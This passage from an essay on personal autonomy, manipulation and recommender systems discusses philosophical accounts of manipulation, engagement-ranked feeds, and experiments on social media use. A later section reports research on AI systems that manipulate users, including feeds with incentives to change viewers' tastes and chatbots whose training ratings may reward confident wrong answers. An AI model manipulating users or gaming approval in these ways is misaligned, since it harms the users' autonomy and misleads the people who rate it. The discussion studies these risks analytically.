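Frankfurt's account gives no basis for distinguishing between them. Bonicalzi and colleagues say that defenders of internalist accounts usually accept the counterintuitive conclusion that someone like Beth is autonomous. Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), argues that she is not, at least with regard to these values. The brainwashers bypassed her capacity to consider and control her values, and she can't now shed the ones they gave her. Her case would be different if she had arranged the procedure herself.

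Unlike Beth, the viewer developed her taste over a year and could have skipped any of the clips, and nobody erased what she cared about before. She could probably also lose interest in clocks, as people do with hobbies. Her reflection in December is therefore better evidence than Beth's would be the next morning.

Beth's case also exposes a weakness in the rough test of whether the holiday reader would stand by her novel after learning that the publisher had paid for the praise. Robert Young proposed a similar test in 1980, in which people display autonomy if they can learn how their desires came about and then either identify with them or get free of them. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could make a person approve of her desires even after she learns their source. Beth might find out what the dean did and thank him. Standing by a choice is therefore evidence, but not proof,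 that it was one's own. The test is still useful for the novel, because a publisher who buys a paragraph of praise has not reshaped the reader's values.

People can also come to approve of poor options without anyone engineering it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference and distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. If the fox could have reached the grapes and still left them, his dislike would not be an adjustment to having no choice.

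Elster's worry may apply to the viewer's loss of interest in cooking. Recipes disappeared from her feed as clock clips filled it, so when she says that she had gone off cooking videos anyway, she may be adjusting to what the app still shows her. If the recipes came back for a few weeks and she began watching them again, that would suggest she had adjusted her tastes to the feed. The worry does not apply to her taste for clocks, because the feed added clock videos to her options.

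### The regress of endorsement

If a desire is a person's own only when she approves of it through a higher-order desire, that higher-order desire seems to need approval through another, and so on without end. Frankfurt first replied that a person can commit herself "decisively" to a desire, which leaves no further question. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters quotes Watson's objection that this reply is arbitrary because it only forbids moving to higher levels. Frankfurt later admitted that his idea was "terribly obscure".

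Frankfurt tried again with the example of someone doing a sum. She can check her answer, then check the check, and so on, but it is not arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same result. Later still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance towards her motive.

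The viewer has thought about her hobby and feels no need to think about it again, so satisfaction would end the regress in her case. But Beth is satisfied too, so Frankfurt's later reply deals with the regress without solving the problem of manipulation. The comparison with the sum is also imperfect, because a sum's right answer doesn't depend on who checks it, whereas the feed may have changed the values the viewer uses to check her desire.

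Christman, Dworkin and Mele instead stop the regress by restricting how reflection may come about. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that both strategies treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter rather than a practical one, which makes it hard to explain how people claim autonomy and settle disputes about it. This criticism has some force in everyday cases. If the viewer's sister says that the hobby is "just the algorithm", the two will probably argue about whether the viewer sleeps enough, enjoys the work and could give it up, not about her second-order desires.

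### Every taste has outside causes

The viewer would not have developed her taste if the formula had ranked things differently. She also would not have developed it if she had gone to bed early that night in January, and someone who plays the cello because a neighbour did would not have that interest if they had lived on another street. Christman starts from the fact that nobody is "self-made", with a will that appears fully formed from nowhere. So the fact that her taste depends on the formula cannot, by itself, make it less her own.

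Incompatibilists about autonomy accept the parallel and draw the opposite conclusion. They think a person does not govern a motive that is fully determined by events outside her control, whatever those events were. On this view, if determinism is true, brainwashing is only a vivid example of something that happens to everyone. The viewer lacks autonomy over her clocks, but she also lacks it over her cooking, friendships and politics, so the feed does not undermine her autonomy any more than other influences do.

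Most other theorists reply that a choice can have outside causes and still be autonomous, as long as those causes leave certain abilities intact. These theorists disagree about which abilities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy from an ideal that few people may reach. People need the concept of basic autonomy to help explain why most adults are allowed to make their own decisions while young children are not, and a theory that denies basic autonomy to everyone cannot help explain this difference.

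This reply is persuasive, but it leaves the harder task of finding a non-arbitrary way to tell which causes defeat autonomy. Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, raises this problem for accounts that rely on causal history. A friend who loves clocks could have produced exactly the same taste as the feed did. The friend could explain her enthusiasm and would probably care how it turned out, whereas the company chose its formula partly to keep people watching. These differences in motive and accountability seem to matter more than whether the influence came from outside.

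An unusual way of forming choices does not have to undermine autonomy. Christman argues that, for any process said to undermine it, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a person who is bored with her habits might tell an app to surprise her for a year. If she understands what she is asking for, the tastes she develops look more like the result of her plan than an intrusion.

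### Recommenders and identity

Bonicalzi and colleagues apply these theories to recommender systems. They distinguish "descriptive" autonomy, which a person has when she meets the conditions for governing herself, from "normative" autonomy, the right to be treated as someone who can govern herself. If a website tries to trick an experienced user and she sees through the trick, she still governs herself, but the site's owners have failed to respect her.

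Some argue that a recommender can affect autonomy by changing a person's sense of who she is. The system groups users into categories and recommends accordingly, and what they watch then affects later rankings, which strengthens the grouping. After a year of recommended clock videos, a viewer may describe herself as a clock person, although the category meant nothing to her before. On some accounts of identity, a motive is her own if it fits the story she tells about herself. But if the feed helped rewrite that story, almost any taste it encouraged will fit.

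This is a more serious problem for endorsement accounts than the feed's influence alone. But Bonicalzi and colleagues argue from philosophy and from psychological research on other subjects, and do not measure how often feeds change people's identities or by how much. They also accept that identity is always unfinished. People misread their own preferences and invent reasons for them, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest, so a recommender may sometimes give a person a more accurate picture of her tastes than she had. Bonicalzi and colleagues worry most about systematic steering that exploits common weaknesses for someone else's benefit.

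*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) approaches the same subject through two dimensions of authenticity, volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment, an idea Brown takes from Frankfurt, is acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding is knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. Someone who became a lawyer to please her parents but wants to be a painter lacks volitional alignment. She also lacks self-understanding until she works out why she is unhappy.

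Brown thinks that current recommenders work against alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour. Someone who pauses on a video for twelve seconds may enjoy it, despise it, or have stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking. The pause doesn't show which desires she endorses. This is a good reason to expect frequent mistakes, but "by design" is too strong for some feeds. X's published formula includes the chance that a user will press "not interested", which is closer to a considered judgment than a pause is. A system that doesn't measure endorsement can also still produce desires that people endorse, as the viewer's feed did.

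Recommendations can also improve self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Casey Doyle has argued that people who let algorithms tell them about their own minds give up the work of making up their minds themselves. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question, which House answered herself instead of simply accepting what the algorithms suggested.

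The prompt can be misleading, however. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women, mainly because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and withdraws from her conservative relatives. She has reflected carefully and would probably pass Frankfurt's test, but she is trying to overcome a part of herself that may not exist.

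Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "similar users" means, so that Farah could learn whether the similarity lay in behaviour or location. Engineers often cannot explain this, because the systems form their own categories while searching for patterns. When Black Netflix users reported in 2018 that the films on offer seemed to reflect their race, the company replied that it did not ask for users' race. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that a friendly explanation may be tidy but inaccurate about what the system did. A false explanation could leave someone like Farah worse off than having no explanation.

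### How filtering can extend autonomy

Nobody can compare every available video, book or news story, and Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that a good filter lets people spend their limited attention on options that matter to them. It can also exclude unreliable sources. Relying on expert judgment is often a reasonable way to govern oneself, and a person who insisted on checking everything personally would probably make worse decisions. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that filters can also narrow what people see, for instance by favouring items that are already popular.

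*Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions Joel Anderson's idea that people need social "scaffolding" to develop and maintain autonomy, and that technology can be part of it. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) similarly treats information and cultural resources as preconditions of autonomy. For example, a person cannot choose clock repair if she has never heard of it.

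Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that violations of autonomy matter more when they concern something important. They borrow an example from Charles Taylor, who contrasts restrictions on religion with having to stop at a red light. A feed that gives someone a hobby affects her life less than one that changes her faith, even if both work in the same way. It seems reasonable to ask for more reflection, better explanations and easier ways to opt out when more is at stake.

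More control over the feed would not always help. Brown notes that if House had told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have seen the playlist that made her think. If the viewer had been given complete control in January, she would have asked for recipes. Brown suggests that a system could keep looking for patterns and ask users about them, for instance by telling a user that she often watches material popular with a certain group and offering her more. The viewer could then have decided about the clocks in February instead of December.

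## When does influence become manipulation?

Raz thought an autonomous life requires independence from both coercion and manipulation. Coercion is fairly easy to recognise, but philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The word usually implies criticism, so too broad a definition would make ordinary salesmanship and good manners sound wrong, while too narrow a definition would leave out the publisher who paid for a chatbot's praise.

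### Persuasion, coercion and nudges

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can point out that people shop later on summer evenings, so staying late should bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she openly gives her staff a reason and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who leaves early, she coerces those who have no other job to go to, because she has removed every acceptable alternative, but they still understand what they are doing and why. If she makes the same threat without the power to sack anyone, she manipulates them by misleading them about their options.

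The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for a way of presenting choices that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the fruit at eye level. A surgeon may nudge a patient by saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate, which sounds better than a 10% death rate.

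Defenders of nudges point out that something has to be at eye level, and that the surgeon has to give one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with an example. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival job candidate out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his interview.

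Influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion without being manipulation. For example, few people would call it manipulative to put a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet or to wear a smart suit to an interview, even though the photograph may tell a smoker nothing new and the suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that someone deliberately hides from the person it affects. Suppose a woman who loves martinis plans to spend the evening drinking, although she worries about her weight and thinks she shouldn't. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. She would feel manipulated if she found out, even though she prefers the result. If other friends openly tempted her with martinis, they would be unkind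 but not manipulative, because she would know what they were doing and could take it into account.

Sunstein objects that it is unclear what must be hidden, since hardly anyone knows exactly how a cigarette warning affects them. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers roughly understand why the warning is there, but they would be wrong if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print it so that smokers would take up drinking instead. By this standard, the publisher manipulated the holiday reader if she had no reason to suspect that the chatbot's praise was advertising.

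By the same standard, Susser and colleagues think Uber manipulated drivers with maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. They don't object on this ground to Uber lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening.

Open guilt trips are harder for this account to explain. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. Knowing how guilty she will feel, he tells her repeatedly that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she cancels. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. They argue that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that if she could, she just acted on a bad reason. Their position is consistent, but guilt trips are among the first examples of manipulation most people would give.

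Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the case of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her lack of interest in having children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman's trick stops being manipulation whenever a buyer sees through it. On that view, governments might prefer training the public to be alert over restraining salesmen.

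The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because Susser and colleagues recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they work on a particular buyer. But this approach doesn't help with Mike or with Zaire's advertisements, where the influence is visible.

### Leading people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone trying to move another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion away from their ideal settings. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation.

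This account explains manipulation that involves no falsehood. Jill is afraid that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs, hoping her anxiety will make her easier to bully. What he says is true and she already knows it, but it has nothing to do with their decision.

Guilt trips fit this account when the guilt is excessive, but theorists disagree about how to judge what is excessive. Noggle's 1996 version uses the would-be manipulator's own standard. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by that standard he isn't leading her astray. Other versions use an objective standard, under which he is manipulating her if her guilt is out of proportion to the danger.

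Nagging is a further problem. A teenager who asks for a phone every day until his parents give in has not obviously given them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle replied that people who yield to such pressure act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. This reply fits a parent who still thinks the phone is a bad idea, but another parent might reasonably decide that it is worth buying a phone to have peace at home.

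Hidden help raises the opposite problem. Suppose a video app switches off autoplay at eleven each night without telling anyone, because its designers know few people will bother to switch it back on. The clock enthusiast from the last section gets more sleep, as she wanted, and none of her beliefs, desires or emotions is worse. Noggle's account gives no reason to call this manipulation, but the hidden-influence account does, because the designers secretly relied on her inertia. Some users would probably resent that if they found out.

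### Reflection and reasons

Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Treating manipulation as a matter of degree seems right for nudges. A nutrition label gives shoppers something to think about, while the position of fruit in a shop mostly influences them without thought.

Susser and colleagues point out a problem with the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But if it is justified, the rescuers have apparently engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they needed to, so by Sunstein's definition they haven't manipulated him. Klenk adds that many influences that don't aim at reflection are not manipulative. Quiet music in a dentist's waiting room is probably one of them.

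Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it shows her any reasons she may have to do so. He can be careless in this sense even if he cares very much about her welfare. The meditation app Headspace, for instance, sends users reminders to be mindful. Its designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders to show people why they might want to meditate, but they are if they would have chosen them anyway because reminders keep people using the app.

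On this account, influence can be manipulative whether or not it is visible or harmful. The autoplay default counts as manipulative because the designers want the viewer to sleep but don't try to show her why she should. Klenk thinks Mike's influence counts too, but that is less certain, since Mike may believe that his fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home and may be clumsily trying to make her see it.

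The definition is also very broad. It covers parents who coax toddlers into coats, and it covers many sellers. Klenk accepts this, and even allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, because on this view manipulation isn't necessarily wrong. But someone who complains of manipulation still has to explain what was wrong with it.

A third case separates the accounts differently. Suppose the clock enthusiast's feed has learned from watch times that tired people keep watching when a clip ends just before the repaired clock starts to tick, so it shows her more of these clips after midnight. Nobody at the company has noticed the pattern.

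| Account | Open guilt trip | Hidden default that helps | Feed using a weakness nobody identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation, since nobody meant to hide anything |
| Trickery (1996 version) | Only if the influencer thinks the guilt is unwarranted | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, since nobody is trying to lead her astray |
| Too little reflection | Probably manipulation | Manipulation to a large extent | Manipulation to a large extent |
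| Careless influence | Manipulation, unless he is trying to show her a reason | Manipulation | Manipulation by the company, if it wants her to watch and doesn't care how |

Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that instances of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. This is sensible advice for designers, who can decide whether to hide a default without first settling whether doing so counts as manipulation.

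Researchers who measure manipulation by AI define it differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from her. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. A chatbot that openly made a user feel guilty for ending a conversation might meet the second definition but not the first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often use the term for influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding", which, taken literally, would include almost every feed. Two studies that report how often chatbots manipulate people may therefore be counting different things.

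### Can a system manipulate without intentions?

Susser and colleagues require intent for manipulation because people expect accidental influences on their choices but not meddling. Among humans, though, the intent can be fairly loose. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them without consciously intending to. Small children also seem able to manipulate adults before they can form complicated plans.

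The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible views on whether software can manipulate people. One could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does and so an algorithm cannot manipulate. Algorithms could also be said to manipulate only in a looser sense, or to have an influence that is merely "manipulation-like". Or one could attribute the manipulation to designers who were careless about how their system would influence people.

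The last answer fits the midnight feed best. The company wanted people to watch for longer and let the software find out how, which is close to Baron's combination of aim and recklessness. The company can therefore manipulate the viewer through a weakness that none of its staff could name. If the engineers had searched carefully for such patterns and missed this one, they would not be reckless, though the viewer would lose just as much sleep. In that case, it seems more accurate to call the influence manipulation-like, but the company should still fix it.

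*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources of intent, including the product's purpose, its user's intention and the system's foreseeable effects. Judging a system by its foreseeable effects is closer to a test of negligence than of intent in the ordinary sense. This test suits software well because it doesn't require determining what a program or a large company intended.

Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could avoid manipulation even in principle, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. This argument is less convincing for current chatbots, which can give detailed reasons for and against buying a novel. The harder question is whether a chatbot gives those reasons because they bear on the reader's decision or because people who read them tend to buy.

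### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divide manipulation into four dimensions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and focus particularly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the person:

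clip shown tonight → viewer's tastes next week → watch time next week

A recommender system has an incentive to change a viewer's tastes if its reward includes next week's watch time, but not if it optimises only her response to tonight's clip. Even in the second case, a company that keeps retraining and adjusting the system to raise profits may end up selecting versions that change tastes over the long run. Chatbots can have similar incentives. If people rate their answers during training, a confident tone may win approval for wrong answers.

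A system with an incentive to influence people may lack the data or ability to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent as a criterion, without claiming that software has a mind. They say a system intends an influence if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. For example, engineers could add the missing endings to the clock clips. If the feed then kept tired viewers watching in another way, that would suggest the original effect was not an accident. There is no agreed measure of intent, but without this criterion, a system that tries recommendations at random could count as manipulative when it occasionally hits on a harmful one.

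Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking her whether she is aware is an unreliable way to measure it, because the question may prompt her to say yes, and she may be wrong about how the system works, as its designers sometimes are. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't accept it. But parents who give in to nagging are neither persuaded nor, in any ordinary sense, coerced, so this view has the same trouble with open pressure as Susser and colleagues' account.

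Deciding whether a feed harmed the clock enthusiast requires comparing her with how she would have been without it. The differences between her in January and in December can't all be counted as damage, because people change anyway, often for the better. But "without the feed" might mean a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. Someone would also have to judge which changes were bad. Some researchers avoid that judgment by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more from them is manipulative, even though students may use it for exactly that reason.

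Influence can also be covert without being harmful. Making people organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues note that one could call this beneficial manipulation, or say that it still does harm by overriding deliberation.

### Does manipulation always reduce autonomy?

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation undermines both usual conditions for autonomy. A person who doesn't know that someone has arranged her options to influence her can't deliberate about them competently or endorse her decision as authentically her own. This holds even if she would have made the same choice anyway. They cite Scanlon's remark that he wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

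Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, criticise a companion article by the same three authors. They argue that the link between manipulation and lost autonomy is at most empirical, like the link between bottles and plastic, and does not hold by definition, as the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried does. On this view, manipulation need not involve a loss of autonomy, just as a bottle need not be made of plastic.

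Klenk and Hancock's main example is Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough to free herself from social convention. The app reminds her of her goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped them, and suggests reasons for changing that its algorithm rates as good. She drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about all this and endorses it, yet Klenk and Hancock say she seems manipulated, because the app has so much influence over her life.

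The example is not very persuasive. Cordula chose the app for this purpose and knows roughly what it does, so Susser and colleagues could deny that anyone manipulated her. Her case also seems not to count as manipulation under Klenk's own later definition, since the app is built to show reasons to her.

Klenk and Hancock have a better argument. A person's endorsement of an action has a chain of causes behind it, and a manipulator could have interfered at any point. If a single interference destroyed autonomy, hardly anyone would have any. A man whose brother once tricked him into trying the cello can still be playing it for his own reasons thirty years later.

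Sarah Buss went further in 2005, arguing that a manipulator does not take away his target's ability to govern herself, because he normally leaves the choice to her and relies on her to make it. She also denied that autonomous people would always reject manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it and most people would not want to give up romance. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, report that Buss considers it a metaphysical error to think that deception and autonomy essentially conflict, and they disagree with her about how much autonomy explains. Taylor takes a similar position to Buss in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that a person's ignorance or false beliefs do not compromise her autonomy over her decisions.

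One reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve the ends one has chosen, and false beliefs get in the way of that. The holiday reader wanted a book she would enjoy. If the chatbot praised a dull one because its publisher had paid, she still made up her own mind, but she was less able to get what she wanted. Buss and her critics may partly be talking about different things: the capacity to decide, and the ability to decide well, which a manipulator can damage while leaving the capacity to decide intact.

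Manipulation can protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided, after long thought, to leave an abusive partner, and when she wavers, a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend has interfered with one decision to support another that she cares about far more. Honest help would have been better if it would have worked, but it would be odd to say that she now has less control over her life than if she had gone back.

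So manipulation alone does not show that a user failed to choose freely. The woman who gave up her martinis read accurate articles about something that already mattered to her, and she acted on her own reasons. Her friends manipulated her, by Susser and colleagues' definition, but they did it by giving her information she could use. The publisher's paid praise is more troubling because it may have given the reader a false reason. Beth, whose dean had her values replaced overnight, lost far more than the woman or the reader did.

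People can also lose autonomy without being manipulated. An Uber driver can see that the app has lined up his next passenger, but he still has less control over his evening if he keeps driving because each new ride arrives before he has had time to think about going home. The clock enthusiast would be in the same position if she knew about autoplay and still couldn't stop watching the night before an exam. A clearer explanation of the feature would probably do little for either of them, but a pause before the next ride or clip might do more.

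## Does what people click on and keep using show what they want?

If the clock enthusiast finishes fourteen clips on the night before an exam, a video feed that ranks by engagement will offer her more of the same. Engagement means measurable use, such as clicks, replies and watch time. Companies that rank by it assume that behaviour shows what people want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is what people say they want, as when she tells a friend that she would like to be asleep by midnight.

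Companies have good reasons to rely on behaviour, since recording it takes no effort from users and people can describe their own tastes flatteringly. Taken strictly, though, the assumption that behaviour shows what people want can never be wrong. Crook points out in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that under revealed preference theory, all uncoerced behaviour satisfies people's preferences by definition, so no one can freely act against their own interests. Crook instead judges behaviour against higher-order goals, such as health or a career, which people choose on reflection and reconsider from time to time.

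### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills it could make matters worse.

Their mathematical model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every clip the impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the clip appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value v from each clip until it has had enough, and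 after each clip there is a probability q that it still wants another. Watching a clip also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1−q) clips on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1−p) clips:

expected clips = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't open the app.

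Suppose that for the clock enthusiast W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. She wants to watch ten clips on average, and each leaves her 0.5 better off, so with no impulsive viewing her net benefit is 5. The engineers then start cutting clips just before the clock ticks, which raises p to 0.8. She watches four more clips that she doesn't want, and her net benefit falls to 1. The engineers see that sessions are 40% longer and conclude that she likes the new clips.

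If they raise p to 0.9, the wanted clips no longer make up for the unwanted ones, and she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only p changes, the value of p that maximises engagement gives the user zero net benefit. In this example, that happens at fifteen clips.

But clips that are harder to stop watching may also be better. The last column of the table assumes that v rises with p, from 1.5 to a maximum of 2.

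| Moreishness (p) | Clips per session | Net benefit if the clips are no better | Net benefit if the clips also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 19, if she opens the app | −4, so she stays away | 0.5 |

Up to p = 0.8, sessions are equally long whether or not the clips improve, so the engineers can't use session length to tell whether they are helping her. When the clips do improve, a small increase in engagement goes with a better evening, but a large increase goes with a worse one.

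The model still partly supports revealed preference. The user can lose control within a session, but she accurately predicts how a typical session will go and opens the app only if she expects it to be worth it. If real people behaved this way, the fact that they return to an app every night would show that it did them some good. That inference fails if people don't foresee their own lapses, or if they return for some reason other than enjoying the app.

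### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. The 806 American participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feeds. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

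Users rated posts from the engagement-ranked feed only slightly higher than posts from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and its political posts were also much angrier. In Twitter's earlier experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed, so that feed looks better when judged by time spent than by users' ratings.

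The gap is real but modest. The engagement-ranked feed did slightly better overall, even though it was compared with posts from accounts that users had picked themselves. The survey also required participants to judge every post, whereas on the site they could have scrolled past the ones they disliked. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general.

### Paying to use less

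A survey can show that people disapprove of some of what they watch, but not that they would watch less if they could. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested this with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

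Another group could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who trusted their self-control would have little reason to pay for a tool that locks them out of Instagram.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less (48 minutes a day) if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. The estimates also varied widely between people, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% did not want to change how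 much time they spent on their phones.

The experiment has other limitations. It took place early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. The researchers also guided participants through choosing limits that matched their stated ideal, so a setting buried in a menu would probably have a smaller effect.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) also reports that people seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. This weakens a reassuring assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that users foresee their lapses. Someone who opens an app intending to spend five minutes but regularly spends fifty has not shown that she thinks the fifty minutes are worthwhile.

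People can use an app too much and still get a lot out of it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. When the paid group cut down, their overall well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, and their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

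### Whose act is a lapse?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, but this assumption is open to challenge. Suppose the clock enthusiast decides on Sunday to watch for no more than half an hour a day, then watches for two hours on Tuesday after a miserable day at work. Nobody deceived her, and she knew about her rule. She may even have had a decent reason to break it that hadn't occurred to her on Sunday, since people can be too strict when they plan.

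Tuesday's viewing seems to have been her own act, even if she didn't endorse it on reflection, but that doesn't settle what it shows about her wishes. A father who loses his temper is responsible for shouting at his son, but his shouting doesn't show that he wants more chances to shout. Likewise, the clock enthusiast can be responsible for her two hours of viewing even if the app's engineers are wrong to take them as a request for more.

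Sometimes people's plans are a better guide to what they want than what they do when they break those plans. In the experiment, the limits reduced use by about the same amount throughout the 12 weeks, although participants could have raised them for the following day at any time. If participants had set the limits only in a passing mood of self-improvement, the effect would probably have faded.

### Using a platform one would rather abolish

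People can also keep using something they dislike without any lapse of self-control. Suppose everyone else on a student's campus uses Instagram. If she stays off it, she misses invitations and jokes, which leaves her $10 a month worse off than if Instagram did not exist. If she joins, she is only $4 a month worse off. She sensibly joins, and she would want at least $6 a month to leave on her own, but she would pay up to $4 a month to have the whole campus leave.

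Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for students like her in an experiment with more than 1,000 people at American colleges. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question again, but told users to assume that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students on their campus to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked whether participants would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves. A random draw could turn the answers into real offers, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

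| Users' average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
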